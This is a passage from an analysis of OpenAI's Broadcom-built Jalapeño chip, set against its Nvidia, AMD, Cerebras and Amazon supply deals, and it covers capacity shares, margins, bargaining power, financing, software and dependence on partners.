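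Nvidia got this exclusivity by backing OpenAI with its own credit, as Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*. It guaranteed up to $105 billion. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has agreed to repay. Dina calls this a promise about the buildings, not about OpenAI's rent. But NVIDIA's essay *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, published the same day, says the support also includes "defined portions of lease and power payments".

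### AMD, Cerebras, Amazon and Broadcom

AMD's deal is firmer than Nvidia's original one. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a definitive agreement for six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with the MI450 series in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys the chips, so it would earn fewer if it deployed Jalapeño instead of AMD's chips.

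The Broadcom agreement contained no such incentive. Converge Digest compared the three deals soon after they were announced and found no disclosed equity or other financial tie in Broadcom's. The deal looked more like ordinary joint engineering and purchasing. Broadcom has since offered to help OpenAI borrow, which makes Jalapeño easier to buy but doesn't reward OpenAI for choosing it.

OpenAI also has a $10 billion contract with Cerebras and lists Trainium, an accelerator Amazon designed for its own cloud, among its suppliers. The table gives the latest capacity figures for the other four suppliers.

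| Supplier | Gigawatts | Period | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12, possibly 16 | Through 2030 | "Existing and planned" commitments, not separated; OpenAI has signed the Ohio lease |
| AMD | 6 | From the second half of 2026 | Definitive agreement |
| Cerebras | 0.75 | Through 2028 | Contract |
| Broadcom (Jalapeño and successors) | 10 | Through 2029 | Contractual commitment for 1.3 in 2027; the rest is a plan |

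The Information calculated that OpenAI's plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom totaled 26 gigawatts in October 2025. Broadcom's 10 gigawatts made up 38 percent of that. Using Nvidia's newer figure and adding Cerebras raises the total to 28.75 gigawatts and lowers Broadcom's share to 35 percent. The share falls to 31 percent if Nvidia takes up its option in Ohio.

Broadcom's ten gigawatts seem to have been an addition to OpenAI's existing chip deals from the start. Before the Broadcom deal, the talk in the industry was that OpenAI wanted about 17 gigawatts in total, according to The Next Platform, and the Nvidia and AMD deals already covered 16.

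### Jalapeño's share in 2027 and 2028

Of these suppliers, only Broadcom has a public figure for how much capacity it plans to supply OpenAI in 2027, so any estimate of Jalapeño's share depends on assumptions about the others. One simple assumption is that AMD's six gigawatts arrive evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, and Cerebras's 750 megawatts evenly from 2026 through 2028. Ohio adds nothing in 2027 and 800 megawatts in 2028.

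That leaves 7.75 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware outside Ohio, some of which is already running. If it arrives evenly from 2026 through 2030, OpenAI will have 3.1 gigawatts of it at the end of 2027, along with 2 gigawatts from AMD and 0.5 from Cerebras:

1.3 ÷ (1.3 + 3.1 + 2 + 0.5) ≈ 19 percent

If OpenAI instead has all 7.75 gigawatts installed by then, Jalapeño's share is only 11 percent. The table repeats the calculation for 2028, using Tan's figure of five gigawatts for Jalapeño and its successor, and shows how the share changes if OpenAI installs only half of what Tan has forecast.

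| OpenAI's own chips as a share of its capacity | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's forecasts met, Nvidia hardware arrives evenly | 19% | 40% |
| Tan's forecasts met, Nvidia hardware arrives early | 11% | 33% |
| Half of Tan's forecasts, Nvidia hardware arrives evenly | 10% | 25% |
| Half of Tan's forecasts, Nvidia hardware arrives early | 6% | 20% |

The real shares are probably somewhat lower, because the calculation leaves out Trainium and the AMD chips OpenAI already had. The suppliers may also count gigawatts differently.

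Jalapeño would make up a larger share of OpenAI's inference capacity than of its total computing capacity. If OpenAI used half its capacity for inference, 19 percent of the total would be 38 percent of inference. Within two years, OpenAI could then rely much less on Nvidia to answer ChatGPT's users, while relying on it about as much as before for training.

Most of the change would come in 2028, and Tan's figure for that year is a forecast of demand and supply, not a contract. In every row of the table, OpenAI also has more Nvidia hardware at the end of 2028 than a year earlier.

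### Nvidia's margin and Broadcom's

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, which means it spent about $25 to produce every $100 of goods it sold. Large customers hope to avoid this markup by designing their own chips.

OpenAI avoids only part of Nvidia's margin, because it has to pay Broadcom's. Suppose a Jalapeño system also costs $25 to make. If Broadcom earned a 50 percent margin, OpenAI would pay $50. At 67 percent, the average for Broadcom's chip business, it would pay $76. OpenAI would therefore save between about a quarter and a half of Nvidia's $100 price, before paying for its own engineers and the server equipment that Broadcom does not supply.

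The comparison also assumes that $25 worth of Jalapeño does as much work as $25 worth of Nvidia's hardware. In August, SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin produced about the same number of tokens per dollar. The lower margin had therefore not yet led to a clear saving, although OpenAI still had to add speculative decoding.

### A second place in the queue

With a custom chip, OpenAI can also get hardware that Nvidia could not deliver. Nvidia had committed $279 billion to supply and capacity by the summer of 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, and it divides its supply among many customers. Broadcom has reserved its own wafers and memory. OpenAI can draw on both companies' supplies, and a production problem with one company's chip would not necessarily stop deliveries of the other's.

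Jalapeño adds little to the industry's total supply, because custom chips mostly change who gets the scarce parts. TSMC makes both Jalapeño and Rubin, and both need HBM4 and advanced packaging. When these are scarce, a wafer that TSMC uses for Jalapeño is unavailable for GPUs.

Having more suppliers also doesn't protect OpenAI from trouble at TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Cerebras and Amazon. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island would interrupt supply from all five at once.

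More chips help only if OpenAI has the electricity to run them, so it also benefits from hardware designed for its work. The August tests provide stronger evidence of that advantage over Nvidia's Blackwell than over its Vera Rubin.

### Has Jalapeño given OpenAI bargaining power?

By February 2025, people inside OpenAI saw the chip as a bargaining tool, but there is little public evidence that it has lowered Nvidia's prices. Nvidia has evidently not had to cut prices for everyone, since its gross margin rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent in the year to October 2026, even as Jalapeño went from a finished design to working silicon and Google and Anthropic ordered gigawatts of TPUs.

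OpenAI could be getting a discount that an average doesn't show, and it is an important enough customer to ask for one. Nvidia values its OpenAI business at roughly $600 billion through 2030, apparently including the second half of the Ohio site. Spread over five years, that is $120 billion a year, or 28 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue at the October quarter's pace. Losing a customer of that size would hurt Nvidia badly, even though it expects its other sales to grow.

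The Ohio deal is better evidence of bargaining power. Nvidia provided a guarantee of up to $105 billion and agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the landlord, and in return it kept rival chips out of at least half the campus. It would have had less reason to do this if OpenAI had no alternative. But AMD's GPUs were also an alternative, so OpenAI's bargaining power did not come from Jalapeño alone. Nvidia also negotiated better terms for itself, since the first reports, in July, had put the guarantee at $250 billion.

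Nvidia gives another explanation. It says land with power and buildings has become as scarce as memory and packaging, so it secures sites as it does parts. That explains why Nvidia would want the site, but it would not need exclusivity if it expected OpenAI to fill the site with GPUs anyway.

OpenAI gave up flexibility in exchange for this help. Power is its scarcest resource, and it has reserved at least 4.25 gigawatts for Nvidia's hardware, more than three times the Jalapeño capacity planned for 2027. Even if OpenAI's own chips are much better than Nvidia's in 2030, it will not be able to use that power for them without Nvidia's consent.

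### Why OpenAI keeps buying GPUs

Altman has presented OpenAI's accelerators as an addition to its partners' hardware, including Nvidia's. OpenAI said it had leased the Ohio site for "frontier training and growing demand for our products", so it expects to use GPUs there for inference as well as training.

OpenAI's strongest reason to keep buying Nvidia chips is training, because Jalapeño is poorly suited to it. If OpenAI fell behind in training, it would soon have fewer models worth running on its inference chips.

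Nvidia also plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Jalapeño's main year of deployment will therefore coincide with Rubin Ultra's planned release, and OpenAI's second chip will probably have to compete with Feynman. If OpenAI's designs fall a generation behind, it will have to use a worse chip or buy more from Nvidia.

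Customers are also getting faster at installing Nvidia's systems. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. OpenAI and its hosts have yet to put their first Jalapeño racks into service and will have to learn many of the same lessons with unfamiliar equipment.

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive. Kerravala thinks Nvidia can keep to its published plans without Huang, but that it isn't yet clear who will decide what comes after them. The change probably matters little for OpenAI's purchases in 2027 and 2028, because Nvidia has already set its products for those years.

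### What OpenAI needs in place of CUDA

Programmers use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a platform that Nvidia has developed for nearly two decades. It includes compilers, which turn a program into instructions for the chip, and libraries of fast, tested code for common calculations and for moving data between GPUs. Much AI software depends on CUDA, so a company that changes chips may have to rewrite and retest its programs.

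OpenAI needed its own version of each software layer for Jalapeño, from the Gluon language for writing kernels up to the serving software that groups users' requests and moves work away from broken chips. The lower layers work in the laboratory, but the serving software has not yet been tested publicly at the scale of a pod.

This is still a much smaller job than replacing CUDA for everyone. Nvidia has to support weather simulations, drug research and thousands of other companies' programs, while OpenAI only has to run a few language models well. OpenAI's own staff write both the models and the software that serves them, and Codex has reduced the work by writing many of the kernels.

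If AI can write good kernels for a new chip in days, CUDA becomes less of a barrier for everyone, including AMD and Amazon. OpenAI could then move work among its suppliers more easily and would depend less on any of them, including Broadcom. It would still have to maintain code for several kinds of chip and check that a model gives the same answers on each, which a lab using only GPUs doesn't have to do.

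### Nvidia's argument about resale

In its essay on the Ohio site, Nvidia extends Huang's case against single-purpose chips to lending. It argues that if OpenAI leaves, other companies can use the same GPUs, making the chips "rentable and financeable".

Financing is a more serious problem for Jalapeño than a slightly faster GPU would be. Lenders who finance a rack of GPUs can hope to find another tenant among hundreds of companies, but only OpenAI uses Jalapeño. Lenders will therefore want a higher interest rate or a guarantee from Broadcom, and either could reduce what OpenAI saves on the chip.

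Nvidia's argument is weaker in a slump, when many companies would be trying to get rid of GPUs at once. GPUs would still be easier to get rid of than Jalapeños, but perhaps at prices too low to repay the debt.

### Depending on Broadcom instead

OpenAI can get Nvidia's GPUs from many cloud companies, but it can get Jalapeño only through Broadcom. Broadcom also supplies the memory and network switches and may guarantee the debt that pays for them. A dispute with Broadcom could stop deliveries.

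Still, OpenAI has more control over Jalapeño than over any GPU. It chose the architecture and wrote the logic, so it could take a later design to another company. The network uses Ethernet, and other companies also make Ethernet switches, although OpenAI would have to redesign the racks to use them.

Changing partners would be slow because the new partner would have to lay out the chip again, fit its own high-speed circuits and find capacity at TSMC. If this took as long as it did for Jalapeño, OpenAI would have to choose a new partner almost two years before it needed the chips.

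Tan argues that AI developers will need a silicon partner for some time, because few companies can make a competitive chip quickly and in very large numbers. Broadcom sells this service, but OpenAI's experience so far supports his claim, since its small hardware team could not also have done Broadcom's part of the work.

Google's experience only partly supports Tan. Google has designed TPUs for more than a decade and still buys them through Broadcom, so even an experienced customer has found a partner worth paying for. But Google has also brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, for some of its TPU work. This shows that a large customer can divide the work and make its partners compete, as OpenAI hopes to do with Nvidia and Broadcom. It doesn't show that Google can do without a silicon partner, since MediaTek is one too.

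OpenAI may have begun looking for a second partner. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September 2026 and that Broadcom's shares fell. Ehsan asks whether Samsung took any work from Broadcom, and the investors who sold may have been too quick to assume that it did. Samsung makes memory and manufactures processors that other companies design. A memory agreement would not change Broadcom's position. If Samsung manufactured a future chip, OpenAI would depend less on TSMC but would still need Broadcom or a competitor to turn its logic into a physical layout.
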